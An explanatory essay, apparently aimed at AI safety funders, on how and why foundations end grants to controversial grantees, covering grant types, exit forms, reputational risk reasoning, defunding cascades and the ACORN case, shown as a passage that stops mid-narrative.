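# Why Foundations Drop Controversial Grantees, How They Exit, and What This Means for AI Safety Funders

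## How grants work and the ways they end

A grant is money that a funder gives to an organisation or person, the grantee, for an agreed purpose and without expecting repayment. Nearly all grants run for a fixed term. When the term ends, the funder may make another grant of similar size, make a smaller one or stop funding the grantee. Occasionally it stops before the term ends. Food banks, research institutes and civil rights groups build their budgets around these decisions, which a few people usually make in private.

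### Who gives the money

American tax law classifies every charity as either a private foundation or a public charity. According to the IRS's *Life cycle of a public charity/private foundation*, a private foundation typically has one major source of money, such as a family or a company, and mainly makes grants. Public charities include churches, schools and hospitals, as well as groups that raise money from many sources. The word "foundation" has "no precise meaning", according to the Council on Foundations' *Foundation Basics*, and some public charities use it in their names. Knowing who can hurt a funder is more useful for guessing how it will behave under pressure than knowing its legal class.

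An endowed private foundation pays its grants from investments left by a donor, often long dead, so no donor or customer can cut off its income. Its board decides what to fund, and *Who Holds the Keys?* (Smith Arrillaga and Buteau) places much of the power over foundation spending with boards. The government is the outsider with real leverage, because it grants the tax exemption and enforces rules such as the requirement to pay out at least 5 percent of assets a year. Few foundation leaders seem to regard this leverage as an immediate danger. In a survey conducted in August and September 2025, after months of federal cuts and executive orders affecting nonprofits, 14 percent listed forced closure by the government among their worries (Buteau, Smith Arrillaga and colleagues, *A Sector in Crisis*, 2026).

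A foundation whose donor is alive has the same legal form as one whose donor has died, but its staff also have to satisfy the donor. The donor may sit on the board, still be adding money, and have businesses or political relationships that a grantee's opponents can threaten. A corporate foundation is legally separate from the company that funds it, but the Council on Foundations notes that it keeps close ties to the company and tends to fund work near the company's business or its employees' homes. Customers who boycott the company, or employees who petition it, can therefore put pressure on the foundation too, even over a small grant.

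Donor-advised fund sponsors work differently. A donor puts money into an account at a sponsor, which is itself a public charity, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The sponsor makes the final decision, and Financial Planning's *SPLC controversy underscores key limitation of donor-advised funds* urged financial advisers to explain this limit to clients. Simani (2026), in *Wall Street’s Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities*, reported that sponsors held more than $327 billion in assets as of 2024 and received about a quarter of individual giving in the United States. Three big sponsors are affiliates of Fidelity, Vanguard and Charles Schwab, so trouble at a grantee can damage the reputation of a brand that sells investments. A former general counsel of Vanguard Charitable told Simani that decisions to stop donations reflect "reputational risks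 for the sponsoring organizations".

Finally, some public charities raise money and pass it on as grants, which is called regranting. Community foundations, which serve one city or region, are a familiar example. Inside Philanthropy's *What Is a Private Foundation?* describes a test under which at least a third of such a charity's contributions must come from donors who each supply less than 2 percent of its funding. Small donors therefore have influence over these charities that they lack over an endowed foundation. If enough of them leave, the charity loses income and possibly its legal status.

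Governments can pressure all of these funders, sometimes in opposite directions. In April 2026 a federal grand jury indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights group that monitors extremists, on charges including wire fraud. The SPLC pleaded not guilty. The Fidelity, Vanguard and Schwab donor-advised fund sponsors barred grants to it, and a month later 16 state attorneys general urged them to reconsider (Nonprofit Law Blog, *DAFs and Southern Poverty Law Center*). In their letter, the attorneys general reminded the sponsors that many of the signatories are "the chief regulators of nonprofits" in their states (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Donor-Advised Fund Restrictions Affecting Southern Poverty Law Center*, 2026).

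### Grants, and the renewals nobody promised

A project grant pays for one named piece of work, such as a study or a training course. The grantee must cover rent, accounting and the director's salary from other income, or from whatever share the funder allows for overheads. A grantee may spend general operating support on anything within its mission. *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (Buteau, Marotta and colleagues, 2020) found that in the decade before the pandemic, 57 percent of grants were multiyear (lasting at least two years) and 21 percent were operating support, but only 12.4 percent were both. The data came from funders that had surveyed their own grantees. Such funders probably treat grantees better than average, so the share of multiyear operating grants across all foundations may well be lower.

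Some foundations have since loosened their terms. In the 2025 survey, 42 percent of foundation leaders said they had increased unrestricted grants that year, and 28 percent said they had increased multiyear grants. These are shares of foundations, not of grants, so they don't show how much the 12.4 percent figure has changed.

Support that looks steady is often a series of short grants. For example, the Ford Foundation gave the Center for Effective Philanthropy, the research group behind these surveys, $525,000 for April 2022 to March 2023 and $500,000 for the following twelve months. The Packard Foundation gave it $200,000 for 2023 and 2024, $100,000 for 2025, and $200,000 for 2026 and 2027. Each grant was a separate decision, and the funder could have stopped at the end of any term without breaking a promise.

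A grantee's costs continue after a grant ends. Employees expect to keep their jobs, and landlords want leases longer than a year. One nonprofit leader told Buteau and colleagues that it is "incredibly difficult to commit to hiring employees" on twelve months of guaranteed money, so the organisation sometimes offered only temporary posts. Another suspected that foundations keep grants short to keep "the exit door open". A grantee that wants experienced staff therefore has to hire as though its grants will be renewed.

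Funders sometimes unintentionally lead grantees to expect renewal. For *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Kibbe (2017) interviewed 19 people who had been through foundation exits. One described an initiative that the board had approved for five years but the staff believed would last ten. The board declined to renew it after five, and two of the ten grantees were able to continue the work as they had envisioned it.

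*State of Nonprofits 2026* (Grundhoefer, Smith Arrillaga and Buteau, 2026) surveyed 380 American nonprofits in February 2026, and 44 percent reported reduced funding from foundations since January 2025. The share running a deficit rose from 22 percent in fiscal 2022 to 39 percent in fiscal 2025. Among those with a deficit, 56 percent blamed foundation revenue that came in below expectations, which suggests that at least some had budgeted for money, such as grant renewals, that no funder had committed.

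Grantees are even more vulnerable in a field with few funders, such as AI safety. Organisations in this field try to reduce the risk that advanced AI systems cause serious harm. Some research how to make models behave as intended or test them for dangerous abilities, while others work on policy or train new researchers. A few funders pay for most of this work, so a grantee that loses one has few others to ask.

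### Four endings and one bank account

Non-renewal means letting a grant lapse at the end of its term. Suspension means pausing payments, and termination means cancelling the grant before its term is over. A tie-off grant, or exit grant, is a final grant that gives the grantee time to replace the money, usually when the funder has decided not to renew.

Larkfield, an invented policy research group, illustrates the difference in cash. It has 13 staff and spends $1.7 million a year, the medians among nonprofits in the 2025 survey by Buteau and colleagues. Other sources provide $1.1 million a year, spread evenly over the months. One foundation provides the remaining $600,000 a year through an operating grant for 2027 and 2028, paying $300,000 every January 1 and July 1. The grant covers 35 percent of Larkfield's budget but would be only 5 percent of annual giving for a foundation that gives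 $12 million a year, the median in the same study.

Without the foundation's money, Larkfield spends $50,000 a month more than it takes in, so each instalment lasts six months. It also holds a $300,000 reserve. Suppose it finds no new funder and cuts no spending.

If the foundation does not renew, it still pays every dollar it promised. The shortfall begins in January 2029, and Larkfield's reserve runs out at the end of June. Larkfield has a year before then to raise money or shrink if it learns of the decision in July 2028, but only about six months if it learns in December.

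Suppose the foundation suspends the grant on April 1, 2028, while it looks into a complaint. Larkfield's finances are unaffected at first, because the January instalment covers costs through June. When the July payment doesn't arrive, Larkfield starts spending its reserve. If the foundation lifts the suspension on October 1 and pays what it owes, Larkfield's finances recover. Otherwise, the reserve runs out by the end of December. During those months, the director has to decide on layoffs without knowing whether the foundation will resume payment.

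Termination on the same April 1 would affect the account in the same way as a suspension that never lifts, but Larkfield would at least know that no more money was coming. A harsher agreement might also require Larkfield to return unspent money. It would then have to return half of the January instalment, $150,000, and the account would be empty by the end of September.

With a non-renewal and a tie-off grant of $300,000 in January 2029, Larkfield lasts until the end of that year.

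| What the foundation does | Total Larkfield keeps from the foundation | Account empty at the end of |
|---|---|---|
| Terminates in April 2028 and reclaims unspent money | $750,000 | September 2028 |
| Terminates in April 2028 and reclaims nothing | $900,000 | December 2028 |
| Suspends in April 2028 and never resumes | $900,000 | December 2028 |
| Does not renew | $1,200,000 | June 2029 |
| Does not renew, but makes a tie-off grant | $1,500,000 | December 2029 |

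Project grants would make things worse than the arithmetic shows. Larkfield cannot lawfully spend money given for a named study on whatever it needs most that month, so it could have a healthy bank balance and still struggle to pay its rent.

### Five reasons to stop

Whether a grantee could have kept its grant, and how, depends on why the funder stopped. A grantee dropped for poor results could have kept its grant by doing better work. Bridgespan's *Saying Goodbye* (2016), advice to donors from a nonprofit consultancy, suggests that in such cases the funder may hesitate to recommend the grantee to others but could still make a generous last grant to help it improve.

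In a controversy, people object to the grantee's lawful views, statements or associations, and the funder does not want to share the blame, even though the grantee may be doing its job very well. Misconduct involves an actual wrong, such as theft, harassment or false reporting, usually by a leader, and replacing that person may be enough to keep the funding. Under government pressure, the funder fears what officials may do to it if it continues the grant, and it would probably keep paying if they lost interest.

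In a strategy reset, the funder changes its own goals, and the grantee could have done nothing to prevent it. Kibbe traces such changes to new chief executives, the wishes of founders and boards, and fresh evidence about what works. These changes are common. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that 22 percent of foundation leaders had made significant changes to their grantmaking strategy in the previous year. Bridgespan also mentions economic decline, which can force a funder to cut grantees it wanted to keep.

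Real cases mix these reasons. The SPLC's indictment alleges misconduct. The Nonprofit Law Blog describes the charges as politically motivated, which would make this a case of government pressure. The SPLC was also controversial long before 2026. A sponsor that barred grants to it could have acted for any or all of these reasons.

### Why outsiders rarely learn the reason

Private foundations must disclose their grantees and the grant amounts on a yearly tax form, the 990-PF. Inside Philanthropy points out that most foundations have no website, so the form is often the only public record of what they do. It doesn't include grants the foundation decided against, so a reader who notices that a familiar grantee is missing has to guess why.

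A foundation's motive for ending grants can remain unclear even when the decision is famous and the foundation gives a reason. In June 2025 the Gates Foundation told its staff that it would stop making grants to funds managed by Arabella Advisors, a consulting firm whose clients include nonprofits that support Democrats. The foundation had paid or pledged about $450 million to such funds over 16 years, according to TheWrap's *Bill Gates Cuts Support of Nonprofit Network Benefiting Democrats*. In the announcement, the foundation said it was moving towards working directly with partners in the field and did not mention politics. A spokesperson called it "a business decision", according to International Business Times UK's *Gates Foundation Axes Grants to Arabella Advisors, Seeks 'Early Exit'*. But conservatives had been attacking Arabella, and TheWrap described Gates as trying to shield his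 foundation from President Trump's scrutiny.

A foundation that wants to use fewer intermediaries should also cut back on those with no partisan ties, which fear of the White House would give it no reason to do. Testing this would require comparing its grants before and after the decision. Even then, the motives might be hard to separate, since a foundation may already plan to drop intermediaries but not act until political trouble makes it urgent.

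Both sides have reasons to keep quiet. A bland explanation saves the grantee from embarrassment and the funder from an argument or from admitting it was afraid. The grantee may also hope for money later, from this funder or another that is watching. In a May 2026 survey for the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Evolving Foundation Responses to a Sector in Crisis*, only a minority of nonprofit chief executives believed they could be completely honest with their foundation funders about their organisation's challenges. Fear of losing money was among the most common reasons the others gave. Kibbe also quotes an earlier study by Petrovich, who found it "disconcertingly common" for foundations to leave whole fields with little notice and "unclear rationales".

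Some funders publicly explain why they end grants. In June 2026, the New Hanover Community Endowment in North Carolina released more background on why it had withdrawn money for a co-operative grocery store. This allowed Port City Daily to report on the co-op's tax problems as well as the lost grant in *Endowment releases details on grant unraveling, IRS problems with Northside Food Co-op* (2026). When a funder publishes no explanation, outsiders have to infer its motives from timing, leaks and the accounts of people with their own interests to protect.

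## Reputational risk and risk aversion

Reputational risk is the chance that a grantee's conduct or views will damage the funder's standing and so its other work. A controversy over one grantee can harm the foundation's work with all the others, so a foundation that correctly expects serious damage may do more good by ending the grant. Critics often call foundations cowardly for dropping controversial grantees, and sometimes they are right.

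### Bias and good judgment

Risk aversion means preferring a safer grant to a riskier one with a higher expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. For example, a risk-averse funder might choose to help 450 households for certain rather than take an even chance of helping 1,000 or none, although the gamble would help 500 on average. Individuals have good reasons to avoid risk with their own savings, since losing a home hurts more than gaining a second one helps. A foundation has less reason to avoid risk, because its successes and failures tend to average out over many grants, and because the thousandth household needs help about as much as the first.

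Loss aversion means disliking a loss more than one would like an equal gain. A loss-averse funder may weigh possible damage to its reputation too heavily against the good a bold grant could do. Loss aversion requires a possible loss, whereas a funder can be risk-averse even with nothing to lose, as the households were.

Ambiguity aversion means preferring known odds to unknown ones. A funder might fund a drug trial with a 60 percent chance of failing, because records of past trials support that figure, but reject an outspoken activist because it can't tell whether the chance of a scandal is 2 percent or 20 percent.

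These attitudes can make a funder reject a grant that would do more good, so critics can fairly call them biases. But a funder that rejects the same grant because it has correctly estimated the damage to its other grants is not biased. Suppose a foundation funds rural clinics and also a group that wants to abolish the police. If county officials learn of the connection and stop cooperating with the clinics, patients lose care. Philanthropy Impact's *Risk and Philanthropy* (2012), a report on giving in international development, likewise treats reputational risk as a concern because it makes the funder's work more likely to fail. Embarrassment that harms no other work is unpleasant for the foundation's staff but does not hurt beneficiaries.

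### Pricing a controversy

A funder can weigh a grant against the trouble it might cause with a simple rule. It should fund the grant if

S > p × D

where S is the grant's surplus over the next-best use of the money, p is the chance of a controversy, and D is the damage that a controversy would do to the rest of the portfolio, meaning the funder's other grants. S and D need a common unit, and the simplest is the good that a dollar does in the next-best grant. A $1 million grant with a surplus of $0.5 million therefore does as much good as $1.5 million would do elsewhere.

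Suppose a foundation with a $400 million portfolio is considering such a grant. The answer depends on its estimates of p and D:

| Chance of controversy | Share of portfolio's value lost | Damage if it happens | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | $0.8 million | $0.04 million | Fund |
| 20% | 0.5% | $2 million | $0.4 million | Fund |
| 20% | 1% | $4 million | $0.8 million | Decline |

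With an expected cost of $0.4 million, the grant is a close call, and any of the biases could reverse the decision. A risk-averse foundation might prefer the certain result of its next-best grant to an 80 percent chance of coming out $0.5 million ahead and a 20 percent chance of coming out $1.5 million behind. A loss-averse foundation that counted every dollar of damage twice would put the expected cost at $0.8 million. An ambiguity-averse foundation that thought the chance of controversy lay between 10 and 30 percent might plan for 30 percent and put the cost at $0.6 million. An unbiased foundation would also decline if it had good evidence that the damage would be 1 percent, and it would send the grantee the same letter as the others.

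A larger funder can rationally be more cautious than a smaller one, even if they agree about everything to do with the grantee. A 20 percent chance of losing 1 percent of its portfolio's value is enough for the $400 million foundation to decline the grant. For a foundation with a $12 million portfolio, the same percentages give an expected loss of only $24,000, so it should make the grant without much hesitation. The decision changes at a portfolio of $250 million.

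This argument depends on the damage growing with the portfolio while the grant stays the same size. If the larger foundation made a proportionally larger grant with a proportionally larger surplus, the difference would disappear. A large foundation may also be harder to hurt because few grantees or officials can easily avoid it, in which case it should expect to lose a smaller percentage.

When deciding whether to renew a grant, a foundation should count only the damage that leaving would prevent. Opponents can still cite its past grants after it leaves, and leaving may make its other grantees fear being dropped. Suppose the $1 million grant is a renewal and staying has an expected cost of $0.8 million. If the foundation would still expect $0.5 million of damage after leaving, then leaving saves only $0.3 million, which is less than the surplus it gives up. It should stay, even though it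 would have been right to reject the same grantee as a new applicant. One funder's exit can also make staying riskier for the others, as happened with the community organising group ACORN.

### Testing grantmakers for bias

Ettinger and Ettinger (2015), in *Applications of Behavioral Economics in Philanthrophy*, tried to measure some of these biases directly. They put 18 questions, mostly hypothetical choices, to 73 employees of a major foundation, which they didn't name. John R. Ettinger was chief executive of the Helmsley Charitable Trust, an American foundation, and he may well have been surveying his own staff, since the questionnaire asked people which "Trust department" they worked in.

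Respondents were risk-averse with grants, but less so than with their own money. Given a choice between $500 for certain and a coin toss for $1,000, 83 percent took the certain money. Given a choice between certain success with 500 households and an even chance of success with 1,000, 77 percent chose certainty. When the certain option fell to $450 or 450 households, 67 percent still took the certain money, but only 39 percent chose certainty for the households. The Ettingers estimate that staff would give up about $150 of expected winnings for certainty, but only about 40 households.

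The Ettingers describe these answers as loss aversion, although neither question involved a loss. In a better test of loss aversion in grantmaking, they described the same prospects to two randomly chosen groups, using the language of loss for only one. Average willingness to make the grant, on a five-point scale, was 3.74 with the language of loss and 4.03 without it. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five, so this is only weak evidence of loss aversion. A wording test about personal money gave a much clearer result, with 58 percent of one group choosing to gamble and 27 percent of the other.

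Given a $10 million budget, staff also put an average of $1.04 million into drug research with a 5 percent chance of success, 35 percent more than the trend in their other answers predicted. People who overweight a small chance of a cure might also overweight a small chance of a scandal, and so turn down too many controversial grantees. But the survey had no questions about scandals. Its questions about risky grants also included the odds, so it could not detect ambiguity aversion, which may be the most relevant bias when nobody knows how likely a controversy is.

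Even with solid evidence of bias among staff, we would not know how their foundation behaves. Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, an account of how individuals choose under uncertainty. Bromiley and Rau (2022), in *Some Problems in Using Prospect Theory to Explain Strategic Management Issues*, criticise the belief that the theory leads to straightforward predictions about risk-taking by organisations. A foundation's decision also depends on who has to approve the grant and what happens to them if it goes wrong.

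### Who gets the blame

A programme officer finds grantees and recommends them to the foundation. An officer who recommends a controversial group can expect plenty of blame if a scandal follows, because colleagues will remember whose idea it was, but little credit for any extra good the grant does. If the officer never recommends the group, nobody will know what it might have achieved.

Foundation staff seem to recognise part of this problem. The Ettingers described two grant officers to 37 respondents. Alice stayed with a grantee that failed and passed over one that succeeded. Sarah switched from a grantee that later succeeded to one that failed. The outcomes were equally bad, but 25 of the 37 thought Sarah would regret her choice more, because she had acted.

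A preference for inaction works against new grantees, but it may protect existing ones, since dropping a grantee is also an action. Controversy weakens that protection because once a reporter has asked about a grant, renewing it becomes a visible choice that the officer must defend.

Lawyers have an even stronger reason to advise against a grant. Their job is to keep the foundation out of trouble, and nobody judges them by how many households it helps. In the autumn 2025 survey by Buteau and colleagues, 46 percent of foundation leaders listed legal risks among their main concerns, and consulting lawyers was the most common precaution.

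Board members are responsible for the foundation's assets and often have their own reputations to protect. They usually learn about a grantee from a short summary, and a newspaper story may be the only other thing they know about it. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Foundation Governance Today* (2026), which draws on the same autumn survey, reports that 20 percent of chief executives thought their board's tolerance for risk needed to change. In interviews, though, 84 percent described generally positive dealings with their boards. Staff can also disagree among themselves, and one leader described managing some people who feared personal risk and others who were "loath to commit preemptive compliance".

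Admitting failure can be awkward even without a scandal. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says* (2018) described a survey of 119 foundation chief executives. Thirty-seven percent hesitated to share information about failures, and 34 percent felt pressure from their board to withhold it. An officer at such a foundation would have trouble learning which failures the board considers acceptable.

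Requiring several approvals makes a foundation more cautious. Suppose four people review each grant, any of them can stop it, and each independently approves 80 percent of good but controversial grants. Only 41 percent of these will get through.

One of the Ettingers' results fits poorly with this account. Programme staff are the ones who have to defend grants, yet they answered almost every question much like colleagues in finance, operations and other departments. But nobody can be blamed for an anonymous answer to a hypothetical question, so the survey could not show how people behave when their jobs are at stake.

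### What foundations report about their own caution

In May 2026 the Center for Effective Philanthropy asked foundation leaders how they were responding to the federal government's actions since January 2025. Among chief executives, 53 percent named some form of risk aversion as a barrier, and only 12 percent rated their own response as very effective. The samples were leaders of 183 independent and community foundations that each give at least $5 million a year, and leaders of 329 nonprofits from a nationally representative panel (NonProfit Times, *Philanthropy Can Not Fill Gaps Left By Federal Attacks On NPOs*, 2026).

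The 53 percent figure shows that many leaders see caution as a problem, but it doesn't show that this caution is a bias. A chief executive might use "risk aversion" to describe either a board's irrational fear of headlines or its accurate judgment that a grant would invite an investigation. Leaders may also find it easier to blame a cautious board than their own decisions.

In the autumn 2025 survey, 35 percent of foundation leaders named reputational risk as a main concern, but only 11 percent reported backlash or opposition to their foundation's mission, and 9 percent saw a significant risk to its ability to operate freely. Since foundations make many grants, the chance that an average grant causes a backlash must be far below 11 percent. But a controversial grantee is riskier than average, and some foundations may have avoided backlash because they were careful. Only 30 percent of the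 invited foundations replied, and those in the most trouble may have been either more or less willing than others to answer.

Few foundations seem to have a systematic way of estimating risk that they could point to in defending their caution. Winkelstein and Whelpton (2017), in *Foundations Don’t Know What They’re Risking*, report a 2015 telephone survey of 200 funders and 200 nonprofits. Among the funders, 76 percent said they did not ask applicants about possible risks to a project. More than 60 percent said they had the money and staff to respond to an emergency, but only 17 percent set money aside for one. Winkelstein and Whelpton also asked more than 100 foundations and nonprofits for their risk policies and tools. Fifteen replied, sending 19 documents, most of them about financial risk.

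It is hard to know how typical the survey's respondents were, because the interviewers dialled 9,216 organisations to complete 400 interviews and reached no one at most of them. The survey also asked about unexpected disruptions to projects, not specifically about scandals. Winkelstein worked for the Open Road Alliance, which commissioned the survey, and Whelpton worked for Arabella Advisors, the consulting firm in the Gates Foundation case. Both organisations were promoting better risk management. Still, a foundation that never asks about risks will struggle to estimate p or D well.

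Asking may not be enough if grantees are afraid to answer. Winkelstein and Whelpton found that 77 percent of funders thought their grantees felt comfortable requesting emergency money, but only 60 percent of grantees felt comfortable doing so. Grantees were also less comfortable discussing possible problems after winning a grant (52 percent) than while applying for it (60 percent).

In the May 2026 survey, 191 nonprofit chief executives explained why they were less than completely honest with funders. Common reasons included fear of losing money and a lack of opportunities for honest conversation. Leaders who felt able to be honest also rated their funders as more effective. Good funders may encourage honesty, or grantees who are happy with their funders may feel freer to talk. Either way, a funder that cuts grants whenever it hears bad news will probably hear less of it and learn about the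 worst problems from journalists instead.

These surveys cannot show whether foundations reject too many controversial grantees, because respondents cannot report on grants that nobody proposed or on what rejected grantees would have achieved. Foundations could test this better by recording their estimates of p and D when they decline a grant and following the grantees that find money elsewhere. If those grantees rarely caused their new funders trouble, the estimates were too high.

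### Should foundations take risks that others cannot?

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, has argued that foundations should be bolder than governments and businesses. Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) quotes what he calls the discovery argument. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Some valuable social experiments take many years or may well fail, and neither businesses nor elected officials will reliably pay for them.
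2. Foundations do not depend on customers or voters, so they can wait for results and survive failure.
3. Foundations give rich people unusual public power, and they can justify it by doing something for democracy that other institutions cannot.
4. Foundations should therefore use their freedom to pay for such experiments.

Reich's claim about businesses and governments is broadly plausible. Governments do fund basic science, and venture capitalists back start-ups that usually fail, but Reich only claims that we should not "routinely expect" them to take such risks in social policy. A mayor whose school experiment needs ten years to work will face voters well before then. Politicians also have little to gain from funding unpopular groups, so the claim seems especially strong for controversial grantees.

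Foundations' freedom varies more than Reich suggests. An endowed foundation whose donor has died comes closest to having no customers, while a donor-advised fund sponsor has many. Inside Philanthropy's *What Is “Risk” in Philanthropy* points out that politicians can lose office and companies can go bankrupt, but a foundation loses little when a grant fails. The grantee and the people it serves suffer most of the harm. The main exception is government pressure, which can threaten the foundation itself.

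Foundations do not necessarily use this freedom. Ravitch (2013), in *Funding Conventional Wisdom*, agreed that education funders had once played the role Reich described, but thought this had changed about a dozen years earlier, when the Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations receded. Inside Philanthropy notes that the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative have since narrowed their education giving, and that the MacArthur Foundation ended its Big Bets programme. Caution also predates the political pressure of 2025. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Foundation CEO Angst, Moral Imperatives, and Insomnia*, chief executives were already complaining of a "lack of bravery in grantmaking".

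Long time horizons can even encourage caution, since a foundation that plans to exist forever can always wait. In the 2026 survey, 65 percent of independent foundations described their payout rate as typical for them, although endowments had generally grown (Smith Arrillaga, 2026, *We're researchers tracking the nonprofit crisis. Philanthropy's response is not enough*).

Concern for reputation can also take the place of pressure from voters and customers. Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, replied to Reich that public scrutiny made him feel accountable. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich agreed that reputation could hold foundations accountable but did not welcome this, because a foundation that wants to protect its reputation will be less willing to take risks. His objection is consistent, but if foundations ignored public opinion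 as well as voters and customers, people harmed by their experiments would have very little recourse.

That drawback matters for the claim that risk-taking justifies foundations' power. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to Reich, says only that benefits such as discovery may "mitigate somewhat" the harm that plutocratic institutions do to democracy. Risk is also not valuable in itself. Winkelstein and Whelpton compare two housing projects for homeless young people. The project for those with chronic drug problems is more likely to fail and would probably house fewer people for the same money, so a funder would prefer it only if they valued each of its successes more highly.

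Reich's argument gives an endowed foundation good reason to accept experiments that may fail and to tolerate embarrassment that harms no other grant. It gives much weaker reason to accept serious reputational damage. A failed experiment usually costs the foundation one grant, and a large portfolio can absorb many such losses. A scandal can damage the whole portfolio at once, including the other experiments Reich wants foundations to fund.

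## Defunding cascades and the fall of ACORN

A foundation deciding whether to keep a controversial grantee may also watch what the grantee's other funders do. In a defunding cascade, each funder's exit makes the next more likely. A grantee can lose most of its money this way even if only one funder originally wanted to leave.

Several funders can also leave at about the same time without influencing one another. If a newspaper reveals that a charity's director stole money, five foundations may read the article and separately decide to stop funding it. To know whether a group of exits was a cascade, we would have to know what the later funders would have done if the first had stayed. Outsiders usually see only a list of exits, which looks the same either way. The donor-advised fund sponsors that barred grants to the SPLC, for example, may have followed one another or may have had similar rules.

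A single funder may be able to stop a cascade by publicly continuing its support. It can do much less if the other funders are each reacting to the theft itself, because they will want evidence that the grantee has fixed the problem.

### Why one exit can lead to another

Funders may treat an exit as information about the grantee. Suppose a small foundation thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a grantee is badly run. It thinks a large funder would drop a badly run grantee 60 percent of the time and a well-run one 15 percent of the time, perhaps because of a change in strategy. When a large funder leaves, the small foundation should raise its estimate to 31 percent. If another large funder makes its own inquiries and also leaves, the estimate should rise to 64 percent. But if the second funder merely copied the first, the estimate should stay at 31 percent, and a foundation that assumes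 the second funder investigated will be too suspicious of the grantee.

Funders may also fear being the last one left, since critics of the grantee will have nobody else to criticise. For example, a renewal might be worth $0.5 million more than the next-best grant, while a controversy would do $4 million of damage to the funder's other work. If the funder is one of five and has a 5 percent chance of becoming the target, the expected damage is $0.2 million, so the funder should stay. If the other four leave and the chance rises to 25 percent, the expected damage is $1 million. The funder should then leave too, even if its opinion of the grantee hasn't changed, provided that leaving would prevent the damage.

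Finally, each exit weakens the grantee's finances. Larkfield, the invented research group, depended on one foundation for 35 percent of its budget. Once that foundation leaves, anyone considering a two-year project at Larkfield has to ask whether the group will last two years, even if everybody knows the foundation left for harmless reasons.

### Granovetter's threshold model

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how riots and other collective behaviour spread. Each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must act before that person joins. The model also applies to funders.

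Suppose a grantee has five funders, A to E. A will leave as soon as bad news appears, B once one funder has left, C once two have, D once three have, and E once four have. A's exit therefore leads B to leave, then C, D and E. The grantee loses all five funders, although four of them would have stayed if nobody else had left.

If B's threshold rises from 20 to 40 percent and nothing else changes, A still leaves, which again brings the total to 20 percent. But B and C now both have thresholds of 40 percent, so nobody else leaves. The average threshold has risen only from 40 to 44 percent, yet the grantee keeps four funders instead of none. Someone who compared the two outcomes might conclude that the first grantee had behaved much worse, when the only difference was B's threshold.

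News can also lower the thresholds. With thresholds of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent, nobody leaves. A scandal that lowers each threshold by 20 points recreates the first example, and all five funders leave. A worse scandal might lower every threshold to zero. All five would again leave, but this would not be a cascade, because each would have left even if the others had stayed.

The model counts every funder equally, though losing one that provides half the budget does far more damage than losing one that provides a twentieth. It also leaves out funders who return and mistaken beliefs about who has left. Real funders respond to how many exits they believe have happened, so a misleading headline can have the same effect as an exit.

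### ACORN from the theft to the closure

The Association of Community Organizations for Reform Now, or ACORN, began in Arkansas in 1970. It organised low- and moderate-income Americans to campaign for higher wages, better housing and fairer lending, and it registered many of them to vote. Businesses and Republicans criticised it for years. According to the California Attorney General's *Report of the Attorney General on the Activities of ACORN in California* (2010), it had more than 1,300 employees in 2008 and an annual budget of about $25 million. About 10 percent of the budget came from federal sources, a smaller share from states, and the rest from members and supporters, including foundations.

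In 1999 and 2000, Dale Rathke, the brother of ACORN's founder Wade Rathke, embezzled $948,607.50 from ACORN and its affiliates. He spent the money on luxury hotels and trips on the Concorde, according to ACORN documents cited in the Spokesman-Review's *Ex-ACORN officer embezzled*. A small group of executives kept the theft from the police and most of the board. The Rathke family agreed to repay $30,000 a year, which would have taken more than 31 years, and Dale stayed on the payroll at about $38,000 a year.

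Wade Rathke later explained that news of the theft would have put a "weapon" into the hands of ACORN's enemies. He also told the columnist Pablo Eisenberg that disclosure would have put ACORN out of business. Eisenberg interviewed more than a dozen insiders for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *After an Embezzlement, an Advocacy Group Seeks to Regain Trust* (2008). Rathke seems to have feared something like a defunding cascade, but hiding the theft gave funders a better reason to leave than the theft alone would have.

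A whistle-blower contacted funders in May 2008, and both brothers left their posts on June 2. The New York Times reported the story on July 9 (reposted by the forum user ashbeeigh in *ACORN is at it again....oh dear*). By then, representatives of about 30 foundations and large donors were discussing ACORN on conference calls and considering a committee to monitor its reforms.

Some funders had already suspended their grants. The Catholic Campaign for Human Development, the US bishops' anti-poverty programme, had approved $1.13 million for 40 ACORN affiliates for the year starting in July 2008. It suspended the full amount soon after the disclosure and hired forensic accountants to trace its earlier grants, as Sadowski reported in *CCHD ends funding to ACORN over financial irregularities*. The Needmor Fund, a family foundation in Ohio that gave ACORN affiliates about $150,000 a year, also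 suspended its grants in June.

ACORN's new leaders hired lawyers to investigate the theft and accountants to propose better controls. In August, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Leader Covers Charity's Debt* (2008) reported that Drummond Pike, head of the Tides Foundation and a friend of Wade Rathke, had provided what the family still owed. Needmor's executive committee voted in September to resume its grants. Eisenberg expected many other donors to do the same, but he noted that ACORN had large debts, had closed several offices and had laid off staff.

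The Ford Foundation suspended its funding around this time, citing inadequate financial controls. In November the Catholic Campaign ended its support altogether. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Catholic Church Ends Its Support of Acorn* (2008), it now cited concerns about ACORN's voter-registration drives. The Annie E. Casey Foundation stopped making grants in early 2009.

In the summer of 2009 two conservative activists, James O'Keefe and Hannah Giles, visited ACORN offices with a hidden camera. Giles posed as a prostitute and O'Keefe as her boyfriend, and they asked for help with housing and taxes for a brothel that would employ underage girls. O'Keefe released five edited videos between September 10 and 17. In some of them, ACORN workers suggested ways to disguise the income and avoid the police.

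The government reacted within days. The Census Bureau ended its partnership with ACORN on September 11. The Senate voted on September 14 to exclude ACORN from federal funds, and New York's city council suspended its grants to ACORN the same day. The House followed on September 17. On October 1 Congress passed a temporary spending law that barred federal money for ACORN and its "affiliates, subsidiaries, or allied organizations". Common Sense Times' *Acorn Loses Bank of America Backing* (2009) reported that Bank of America, which had been reviewing its grants after the videos, withdrew in September.

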